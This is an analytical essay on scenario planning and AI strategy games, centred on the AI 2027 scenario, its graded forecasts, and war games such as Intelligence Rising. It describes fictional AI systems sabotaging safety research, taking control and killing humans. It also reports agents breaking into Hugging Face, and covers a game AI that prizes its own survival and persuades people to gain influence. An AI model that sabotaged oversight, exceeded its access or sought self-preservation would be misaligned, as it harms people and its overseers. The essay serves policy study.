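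In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play several rounds of a business simulation in which a previously successful strategy stopped working. Players who analysed multiple scenarios were better at switching, mainly because they came to believe in a new strategy, and the size of the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before. This is closer to a test of good decisions than a questionnaire is, because players' results depend on their choices. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that players had to change strategy to succeed. A method that made people change strategy indiscriminately would also do well in it, but would do badly in a game where the right move was to keep the existing strategy.

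### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Scenarios can also make people's estimates worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through many possible futures, such as the ways Quebec might or might not leave Canada. As they considered more possibilities, they assigned more total probability, until their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory were the most prone to this error, though they were otherwise the better forecasters.

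Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, suggests why. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* explains that, under this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events based on how much support each description brings to mind. A list of five specific ways a contract could fail brings much more support to mind than "the contract fails", even though both describe the same event.

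Suppose an official at the benefits agency thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its ten-year AI contract will fail by 2030, and a 70 per cent chance that it will last. A facilitator asks her to consider each possible cause of failure, counting only whichever comes first:

| Outcome by 2030 | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Fails because the agents make too many errors | 20% |
| Fails because the supplier raises its price too far | 15% |
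| Fails because the supplier goes bankrupt | 10% |
| Fails because of a cyberattack | 10% |
| Fails because a new law forbids it | 10% |
| Lasts on the original terms | 45% |
| Lasts on renegotiated terms | 25% |
| **Total** | **135%** |

Her estimate of the chance of failure now comes to 65 per cent, though she has learned nothing new about the supplier. Dividing every figure by 1.35 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but leaves failure at 48 per cent rather than at her first answer.

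If keeping enough caseworkers on standby costs £20 million, and a failure without them would cost £50 million, the staff are worth keeping when the chance of failure is above 40 per cent. Her first estimate is below that threshold and her adjusted one is above it, so the adjustment could lead the agency to keep staff it would otherwise have let go.

If the total exceeds 100 per cent, at least one figure is wrong, but it could be any of them. The official's first answer may have been the mistaken one if she had forgotten that suppliers go bankrupt. A facilitator can reduce such errors by asking how often similar contracts have failed, and by having the official settle on an overall figure before dividing it among the separate causes. The British and OECD scenario sets leave out probabilities and so avoid the arithmetic error, but readers may still give too much weight to whichever part of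 the story has the most branches.

### Better choices without better forecasts

There is reasonably good evidence that scenarios make people consider a wider range of outcomes and prefer plans that are flexible or robust. There is no comparable evidence that scenarios make forecasts more accurate, and some evidence that they make them less accurate. In one experiment on production planning, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios forecast demand less accurately and made worse production decisions, because they relied on whichever scenario matched the latest figure. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of the longest forecasts, such as those in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, which cover five decades ending in the 2040s.

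Both effects could have the same cause. If scenarios make bad futures vivid, people will exaggerate how likely those futures are and will also choose plans that would still work if they happened. On balance this helps people who had been ignoring a disaster, but those who were already worried enough will pay for protection they don't need. Whether an AI scenario exercise improves a department's decisions may therefore depend on what its staff believed beforehand, which organisers could find out with a short questionnaire.

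Whether scenario planning improves decisions also depends on who supplies the background material. Crawford reports laboratory and field studies in which showing managers, executives and postgraduates real but one-sided views of the business environment dramatically changed the scenarios they then built. An agency that was briefed on AI by its own supplier could produce several contrasting futures that all shared the supplier's assumptions.

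Outside the laboratory, studies of company performance struggle to show whether scenario planning causes better results. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 study that linked it to faster growth, higher profitability and higher returns on capital. But the profits may have come first, since a profitable company can afford a planning department, or good managers may have produced both the profits and the scenarios. Companies also differ in how receptive they are. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and argues that interviews held beforehand can help show how receptive an organisation will be. If receptive organisations are more likely both to try scenarios and to adapt well anyway, they will outperform the rest even if scenario planning has no effect.

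Adjusting statistically for size or past profits would help only partly, because company accounts don't measure receptiveness. Assigning scenario planning at random would deal with differences in receptiveness. A government with 60 local benefits offices could choose 30 at random to plan with scenarios and have the other 30 spend the same time on an ordinary forecast, then compare how they coped when a system failed or demand jumped. The government would have to wait for such an event, but with 60 offices one would probably happen soon.

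## Writing one detailed future and testing policies against it

A set of contrasting scenarios shows how much the future could vary, but each scenario has to be short. Some writers instead develop a single future in enough detail for readers to ask why each event happened and what the people involved would do next. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

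The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2027 China steals the weights of its best model. That year OpenBrain's systems go from automating programming to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, AI systems gain control of almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and humanity survives.

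### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland, a co-author, wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the story and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

Alongside the story, the team published forecasts of computing power, security, AI systems' goals, when AI would automate programming, and how soon superintelligence would follow. The story is only partly based on these forecasts. In Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team made the computing forecasts early and used them almost directly in the story. The forecasts of dates came later and mainly explained what the team already believed. Moving the main events to 2028 would have required a lot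 of rewriting, so the team changed little. By publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved later than 2027, but the story's dates had not changed.

The team wrote the race ending first, then a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. Lifland says they tried to write an ending that would turn out well even if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. As a result, the published good ending depends partly on luck. The team also learned from the attempt how much governments would have to do for the outcome to be safe.

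### How likely the story was

The team called the story its best guess, but it never claimed that AGI would probably arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, it explained that 2027 had been its modal, or single most likely, year and that its medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades has 2027 as her mode but a later median. The team also thought that progress from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

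Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, such as whether AI systems would be misaligned. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. For instance, they gave the AI systems specific goals that Lifland recalls rating at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely.

Choosing the most likely event every time would not have worked either. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks the story probably still has too few extraordinary events.

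The main objection to such a scenario, as to any detailed story, is that each added step makes it less probable but more convincing. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how added detail affects professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. No forecaster saw both questions, so none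 contradicted themselves. The invasion probably gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group had not thought of.

Writers can mislead themselves in a similar way. People judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that anyone who has written out one future in detail may overestimate its likelihood compared with futures they never wrote.

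If each 80 per cent already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the story has an 11 per cent chance, however closely the steps are linked. But if each 80 per cent is the chance of a step considered alone, links between the steps can make the story much more likely. In this story, China has more reason to steal a model that can automate programming, and Washington has more reason to intervene after a theft. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance, and each of the other nine has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 50 per cent chance.

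A scenario can also be useful to a policymaker without every step coming true. Lifland thinks that once people defer to misaligned AI for everything, it would take over by one means or another, so the warning would still apply if the scenario were wrong about the biological weapon. The theft of the weights matters more, because it is the reason China is close behind when the committee votes.

The team also responds by stating its uncertainty in notes and supplements, and by writing several scenarios with different starting points. Lifland says the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But a second ending may not make readers less confident. In the experiment on contrast effects described earlier, people who read two opposing scenarios became more confident in their forecasts.

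### How the predictions have held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, averaged by category. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.

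| Prediction for 2025 | Story | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The programming score fell further short of the forecast than it appears to, because models started at 72 per cent and gained only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted.

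In the story, AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If events moved at 65 per cent of the story's pace, this stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, 32 to 51 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

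In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the programming score, which may explain part of the increase. They also reported clear misses. The story's "China Wakes Up" section has Beijing merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. OpenAI and Anthropic do not have the security that OpenBrain has by then in the story. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

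The authors assigned these grades themselves, although they have published the underlying figures. The grades also depend on the assumption that reality is following the story's path at a different speed. The story's most important claims concern 2027 and later, so nobody can grade them yet. One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo objected that its claims about alignment can't be graded at all until something goes wrong. The two authors doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the rise to superintelligence would begin in 2027.

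### The dispute over the timelines model

The original forecast of when AI would automate programming relied on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In some versions of the forecast, each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), partly because it makes the result depend so little on what AI can do today.

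If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. AI that can do a one-hour task would reach a task of about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in 34 months. AI that could only do a one-minute task would get there in 42 months, eight months later. If every doubling took five months instead, the gap would be 30 months.

Titotal also criticised a graph that the team had shared, and Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that it contained an error. The error affects the grading of task length, which has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the one in the graph.

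Lifland had not fully trusted the model. Its forecast for an AI that could outdo human programmers was December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He and his colleagues now say the method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings speed up.

They now give the most weight to uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift is currently 2, uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, full automation would arrive in spring 2028.

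The date still depends heavily on the uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it believes was biased downwards. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff, who have a motive to rate it highly, put it at about 4. In the same calculation, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027. Kokotajlo is encouraged that his three current methods give almost the same answer, though he and his colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

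### A rival picture

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared in the same month as the scenario. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took a long time to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Similarly, a hospital has to test an AI system, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for errors, however capable the system is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and want governments to build resilience to accidents and misuse.

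Slow adoption of AI in hospitals doesn't prevent the events in *AI 2027*, because the crucial changes happen inside one company that has already reorganised itself around AI. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI research has bottlenecks of its own, such as the need for slow experiments or for experience in the outside world. In a later joint article, the two teams agreed that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

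A government could prepare for either view being right. A good system for reporting AI accidents would be useful in both cases, while a treaty to halt AI development makes sense mainly if Kokotajlo's team is right.

Some sceptics have made their own predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. People disagree about whether that was "particularly scary", so they may also disagree about whether the prediction was right.

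### Testing a proposal by writing the world in which it works

The AI Futures Project recommends using this kind of writing to test policies, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who supports a proposal writes a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor ignores its incentives, the writer has to explain why.

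Suppose the plan is to retrain office workers for manual jobs after AI replaces them. The writer then has to say how many such jobs there are and how long automated researchers will take to develop robots that can do them. She may find that the plan works for five years and then fails, which she would have missed if she had written only "retraining programme".

The supporter writes a future to suit the plan, so success proves much less than it would for the benefits agency, which tried its plan in futures that other people had written. The project compares scenario scrutiny to asking a builder for a blueprint, which is a reasonable condition for considering a bid but not a reason to accept it. For modest proposals, it suggests the more demanding question of how far the writer had to depart from the future she actually expects before the policy made a difference.

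The project's best example comes from its own drafting, when the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform human programmers. China might accept, since it is behind and a pause binding both countries would stop the gap from widening. But each government would gain by secretly continuing while the other stopped, and each knows this about the other. Neither can safely stop unless it can check what is running in the other's data centres, and much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The writers went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also changed their views about what governments should do now.

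Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. A programme that began in October 2026 would therefore finish between October 2027 and October 2028. If events move at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI could take over programming by mid-2027, before even a one-year programme had finished. Halstead puts the chance of that milestone by January 2030 at 60 per cent, which would give the programme a better chance of finishing in time. On either view, a government that waited for a treaty before paying for the technology would lose a year or two.

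### From prediction to recommendation

The project promised a second scenario showing how the American government should act, and published it as *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. In it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think should happen, which they call Plan A. Under this plan, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the deal, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The team assumes that the other side has hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent and is using them to train military AI, and calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

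That gives the deal a time limit, and asking what happens next has turned a demand for a pause into a schedule. From the early 2030s the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together, then stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. They use those systems under guard to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence only afterwards.

But the team exempts the United States from its own test by assuming that it makes only good choices, while China and everyone else follow their incentives. A recommendation has to assume that somebody follows it, but officials also need to know what would happen if America followed the plan halfway, for example by signing the agreement and then cutting the inspectors' budget. A reader commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues could not find a scenario in which voters come to fear the AI companies and a president takes them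 over.

A scenario's writer also decides what every other government does, so the Chinese leader in a scenario can be more cooperative than the real one. Outside reviewers can challenge this, though the AI Futures Project admits that a writer may become more confident while still being confused about the parts she glossed over. Scenarios can also be too long for policymakers, since an official with ten minutes can read a list of principles but not a story that continues to the year 2040.

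### Who has read it

About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Vice President JD Vance, the most senior known reader, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too. His answer doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind, since competition with China was already a common argument in Washington.

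Kokotajlo also testified directly to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. The hearing was about attacks by AI agents. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the chairman, Josh Hawley, repeatedly argued that developers should pay for the harm their products cause.

Liability is one of the project's examples of a policy that misses the main problem. In its scenario, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using a system it can't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit barely affects that decision. Hawley was concerned with the attack on Hugging Face, after which both the victim and the company responsible still existed and could go to court. The project accepts that liability could work in that kind of case, so he and Kokotajlo would first have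 to agree on which future they were trying to prevent.

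## Strategy games about the race to advanced AI

In a war game, unlike in a written scenario, different people choose what each government does. Some of them want each other's plans to fail, and they can think of things the planners missed. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) repeats a remark by the Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling, who was a war gamer there, that people can't list the things that have not occurred to them, however intelligent they are.

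The race to build advanced AI looks like a good subject for a game. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argue that role play is most useful when the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, the parties are in conflict, large changes are likely, and nobody knows the full range of options. All three helped design Intelligence Rising, which probably has the fullest published record of any AI strategy game.

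### How a war game works

Each player gets a role and goals. The head of an AI company might want to be first to human-level AI, while the president wants to win the next election and stay ahead of China. Players also know different things. The company head knows how far her research has got, but the president knows only what she tells him or what his spies find out. Players make their moves, an umpire decides what happens, and the next round starts from the result. In the debrief, players learn what the others were hiding and can argue with the umpire's rulings.

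Adjudication affects the result more than any other part of the design. Suppose the player running China tries to steal an American company's best model. Under rigid rules, the umpire compares China's cyber strength with the company's, looks up the odds in a table and rolls dice. Any other umpire would reach the same odds, but the rules cover only moves the designer thought of in advance. If the player decides to bribe an engineer instead, there may be no rule for it.

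Under free adjudication, the umpire judges what would happen. Some Prussian officers turned to this method in the 1870s because the tables in Kriegsspiel made the game so slow. Players can try anything, but the results depend on what the umpire believes about the world.

In a matrix game, a player says what she wants to happen and why it would work, the others say why it wouldn't, and the umpire turns the balance of reasons into odds. In one common version, she rolls two dice and needs a total of 7 or more, which gives her a 58 per cent chance. Each good reason adds one to her roll and each good objection subtracts one. With two more good reasons than objections, she needs to roll only 5 or more, and her chance rises to 83 per cent. Everyone can hear and dispute the reasoning, but a persuasive speaker has an advantage, and a false belief that everyone in the room shares will affect the odds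 without being challenged. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a more numerical form, in which the matrix compares the resources that players have or commit.

They also summarise a classification by Elizabeth Bartels of RAND, who distinguishes four purposes of policy games:

- system exploration, which draws out how experts think a problem works, such as how the theft of a model could lead to war
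- alternative conditions, which compares decisions made in different circumstances, such as with and without a way to inspect data centres
- innovation, which looks for options nobody has considered
- evaluation, which judges players' decisions against a standard, such as whether a cabinet followed its own emergency plan

Games of all four types collect information for policymakers. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, though its designers also use it to explore possible futures. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, lists the game's first aim as making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. The designers use "radically transformative" to mean AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

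### One turn of Intelligence Rising

The game began as free-form role play, and the designers added rules from 2019. A session takes about four hours, and each turn covers two years. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power.

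Each turn, a team takes two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", where early advances unlock later ones. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Radically transformative AI is at the top of the tree.

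In an invented turn set in 2028 and 2029, the teams might first negotiate, and Alphabet might promise the American president that it will share its safety research. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

| Team | Policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Offers visas to AI researchers; proposes a safety treaty | Safety tools |
| China | Invests in chip factories; secretly breaks into Alphabet's network | Cyber weapons |
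| Alphabet | Advertises itself as the responsible developer; opens laboratories in Europe | Secretly, a more capable language model |
| Tencent | Funds university scholarships; recruits Alphabet's staff | New consumer products |

The facilitator, who acts as umpire, resolves all the moves together. Alphabet has put five units of research capacity into its secret project and rolls one die for each. If a six counts as success, Alphabet has a 60 per cent chance (1 − (5/6)⁵) of rolling at least one. The project succeeds. The facilitator then compares China's cyber power with Alphabet's and rolls for China's break-in, which also succeeds. China now has a copy of the new research, which Alphabet still thinks is secret.

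The scores change next. Alphabet's advertising raises its soft power, Tencent's products add to its budget, and China's new weapons raise its cyber power. Finally, the facilitator describes the state of the world. AI products have put many office workers out of work, and no team has spent an action on helping them, so global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 6. The American team might have wanted to help, but it had already used its two actions. The designers limited the number of actions to make players decide what deserved their attention.

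The game usually continues until someone deploys radically transformative AI, and a dice roll then decides whether the system is safe. Several teams often deploy such systems on the last turn. Each team rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad outcome for everyone. If each of three systems has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. More developers therefore mean more danger in the game, but this result depends on the rolls being separate. Companies that all used the same safety method might well succeed or fail together.

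### What happened in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours in total. Five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups. Of these, 22 were for university courses, other training programmes, academics and students, seven for think tanks and charities, four for AI companies, two for insurers and three for groups listed as "other". Governments are not listed as a category. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

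Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from the facilitators' experience of these games. The facilitators had filled in a form describing events for only 17 games and had written client reports on about a quarter. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from that facilitator's sessions. Working separately, each then listed what decision-makers need to know, what kept recurring in play, and how his own views had changed. The three then sorted their answers into groups together. The resulting list of themes includes few counts, and most frequencies are given in phrases such as "in most games" or "quite a few".

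Gruetzemacher and colleagues also name the rules connected with most of the patterns they saw, which makes the patterns easier to judge.

| Pattern | What players did | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Technology companies almost always raced when all research was public | A team's research capacity determines how fast it advances, and teams have their own conditions for winning |
| Espionage | Stealing models or research secrets was among the most common events | Teams have cyber power and can act in secret |
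| Fragile cooperation | Few games produced a deal to slow AI or develop it jointly, and usually at least one party cheated | The facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Slow government | Governments mostly reacted to harm from AI that companies had already released | New AI creates new problems, which lower stability if nobody deals with them |

By the fourth turn, stability had typically fallen from 7 to 2 or 3. Military conflict never improved the ending, but in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to take over the Taiwanese factories that make the most advanced chips.

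In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though players in company roles had spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. Players who paused earlier, before anyone could build such a system, often reached a good ending.

One online game shows how a deal to limit AI research could collapse. After six years of game time, the American team got China, Tencent and Alphabet to stop most research on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. But China had been building up cyber power and was close to winning the game with it. The Americans agreed to let Alphabet develop cyber weapons in breach of the deal, but Alphabet pursued human-level AI instead. Alphabet's player did this publicly because they hadn't understood how secret moves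 worked. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China still won, spent years checking its own AI before deploying it safely, and then imposed communist rule on the world.

### Two other games

Unlike Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise, which explores the world of its *AI 2027* scenario, has a person play the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI for an afternoon. A dozen people sat round a table, with one playing the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace set out in the scenario.

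The AI's values are decided by chance because, in the project's view, nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. Adler rolled dice and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival above what was right for humanity. The group could therefore play without first settling whether real AI would be misaligned, but someone still had to decide which sets of values were possible and how likely each was.

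One player took part in two versions of this exercise. The humans easily won the first, in which the American government led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. That government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expected the real one to be. In the second, which the AIs won easily, China was the cautious and competent government, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

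The player attributes this to what each government could expect without a deal. In the first game, the United States was likely to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy with almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China had less computing power and less influence abroad than the United States, and little to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk. If this is right, people who want a pause should put most of their effort into persuading Washington.

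This is what Bartels would call an alternative-conditions game, since the organisers changed which government was cautious and compared the outcomes. But the player describes only one session of each version, and the AI's values are drawn afresh each time. Even if humans had a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever government was cautious, they would win the first game and lose the second a quarter of the time. The second game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. The explanation about bargaining power is more convincing than the result, because anyone can check it against what the two governments control.

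The third game, Tsunami, comes from the RAND centre that also runs the "Day After" crisis exercises. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI would affect relations between countries. It simulates national leaders who have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami covers how countries use AGI as well as how they get it, whereas Intelligence Rising usually ends at about the moment a team deploys it.

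RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave as AGI arrives and how to design games about such policy questions. The design lessons are easier to establish. A designer can see whether the rules confused people or the session ran out of time, but to learn how nations would behave, she has to assume that her players decide as real leaders would. RAND is suitably modest, saying the game only begins to show how AGI will affect geopolitics.

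### What a recurring outcome shows

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the rules of Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments act early. Governments fall behind in most games, which shows only that players rarely acted early enough to prevent this. The games therefore can't validate growing alarm that runaway competition will drive the reckless adoption of unsafe AI, although Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that they do.

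In the games, China found it easier than the United States to nationalise its AI companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this often helped China. But facilitators made the American team pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress and lawsuits from the companies. These are sensible assumptions about American politics, but the games provide no evidence for them.

The rules may also explain why players in government roles proposed so few good policies. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research on governing the most advanced AI, but the study excluded games that used it. If governments did much better with the tree, the problem in the earlier games was partly that players didn't know their options, whereas real ministers have advisers who can tell them. Comparing the two sets of games would be a useful test, especially if the same facilitators ran both.

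Win conditions have a similar effect. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay about a planned game for dozens of people, considers a rule under which everyone else loses if the AI wins. Players would then try to hold the AI back while sabotaging each other. A game without win conditions would feel more scientific, but the essay suggests that players need some way to win to find it satisfying. In the game that ended in nuclear war, one American player realised that another team's victory was better than everyone losing, but he didn't act on this because he thought it would spoil a competitive game.

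The facilitator matters as much as the written rules. In the same game, the player running China had thought only of anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet. The facilitator then told him privately that other countries would accept the use of military force, and the player attacked California. The three facilitators also ruled differently on nationalisation and on whether an advanced AI system was safe. They helped create the game, ran it, regularly exchanged experiences, supplied the lessons and co-wrote the study, so their accounts are not independent of one another, even where they agree.

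Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this. They have been recruiting more facilitators and would like other teams to build AI games and compare results. Avin and colleagues add that the debrief lets players challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. But a debrief comes too late to change the game, and students may hesitate to correct an expert. The AI Futures exercise has different designers, though they too work on AI risk. They drew on earlier exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, and their exercise takes its pace from that scenario. If the exercise turns out like the scenario, the agreement is therefore weak evidence for either.

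The designers argue that players' expert knowledge makes the games more realistic. This is plausible for the company roles, since some players worked in AI development, but much less plausible for the Chinese government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. They also found that players made China at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which shows how Westerners interested in AI imagine China. The player who ran China in the nuclear game asked for the role because he expected kind and trusting opponents and wanted to teach them to be careful around ruthless ones.

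The choice of players can strengthen a game's result. If players who already worry about AI safety never delay deployment, executives who worry less seem unlikely to delay it either. But players risk nothing real by deploying. They have also been playing for hours by the time they decide, and a team that waits may never find out how the scenario ends.

The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, so that players would consider that it might surprise them and because a short timescale kept the politics familiar. Avin and colleagues stress this bias in every debrief. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found, to their dismay, that the faster pace had been more accurate. This supports the game's timetable, but it doesn't show that companies and governments would behave as the players did. The game also cast giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft as the companies, whereas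 start-ups came to lead much of the actual work.

No designer has a good answer to the last problem, which is that a human can't play a superintelligence. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. A win for the humans is weak grounds for confidence, because their opponent was only a person with an afternoon to think. A win for the AI may be more informative, since a smarter opponent could presumably do at least as well, but only if the plan would work outside the game, and the facilitator decides whether it would. In the two versions described earlier, AI systems gained much of their influence by persuading people, and the player who reported on them wasn't sure that real systems would be so persuasive. Language models can also take roles, as they do in the *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), but they aren't superintelligent either.

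## Two-hour crisis exercises for officials and companies

RAND's Day After exercises have no opposing teams, so nobody has to play a superintelligence. About a dozen people hear about a crisis, act as a government cabinet for two hours, and say what they would do and what they wish somebody had prepared. By autumn 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions on nine AGI crises, which Girven puts at more than 1,400 player hours.

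### From nuclear weapons to AGI

The method dates from the early 1990s, when the US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with more than 200 officials, congressional staff, military officers, journalists and policy researchers. The crises were a breakdown of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict between two states in South Asia. Each series produced a report on an imaginary president's options.

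The exercises were meant to survey the views of policy specialists in Washington. In the Soviet and South Asian crises, most players reluctantly preferred to stay out because they saw no vital American interest immediately at risk. In the other two, they mostly favoured military action, preferably without nuclear weapons. Changing the crisis therefore let the researchers see what the players' answers depended on. Such a survey can accurately record opinion in Washington, but the players could all be making the same mistake about nuclear strategy.

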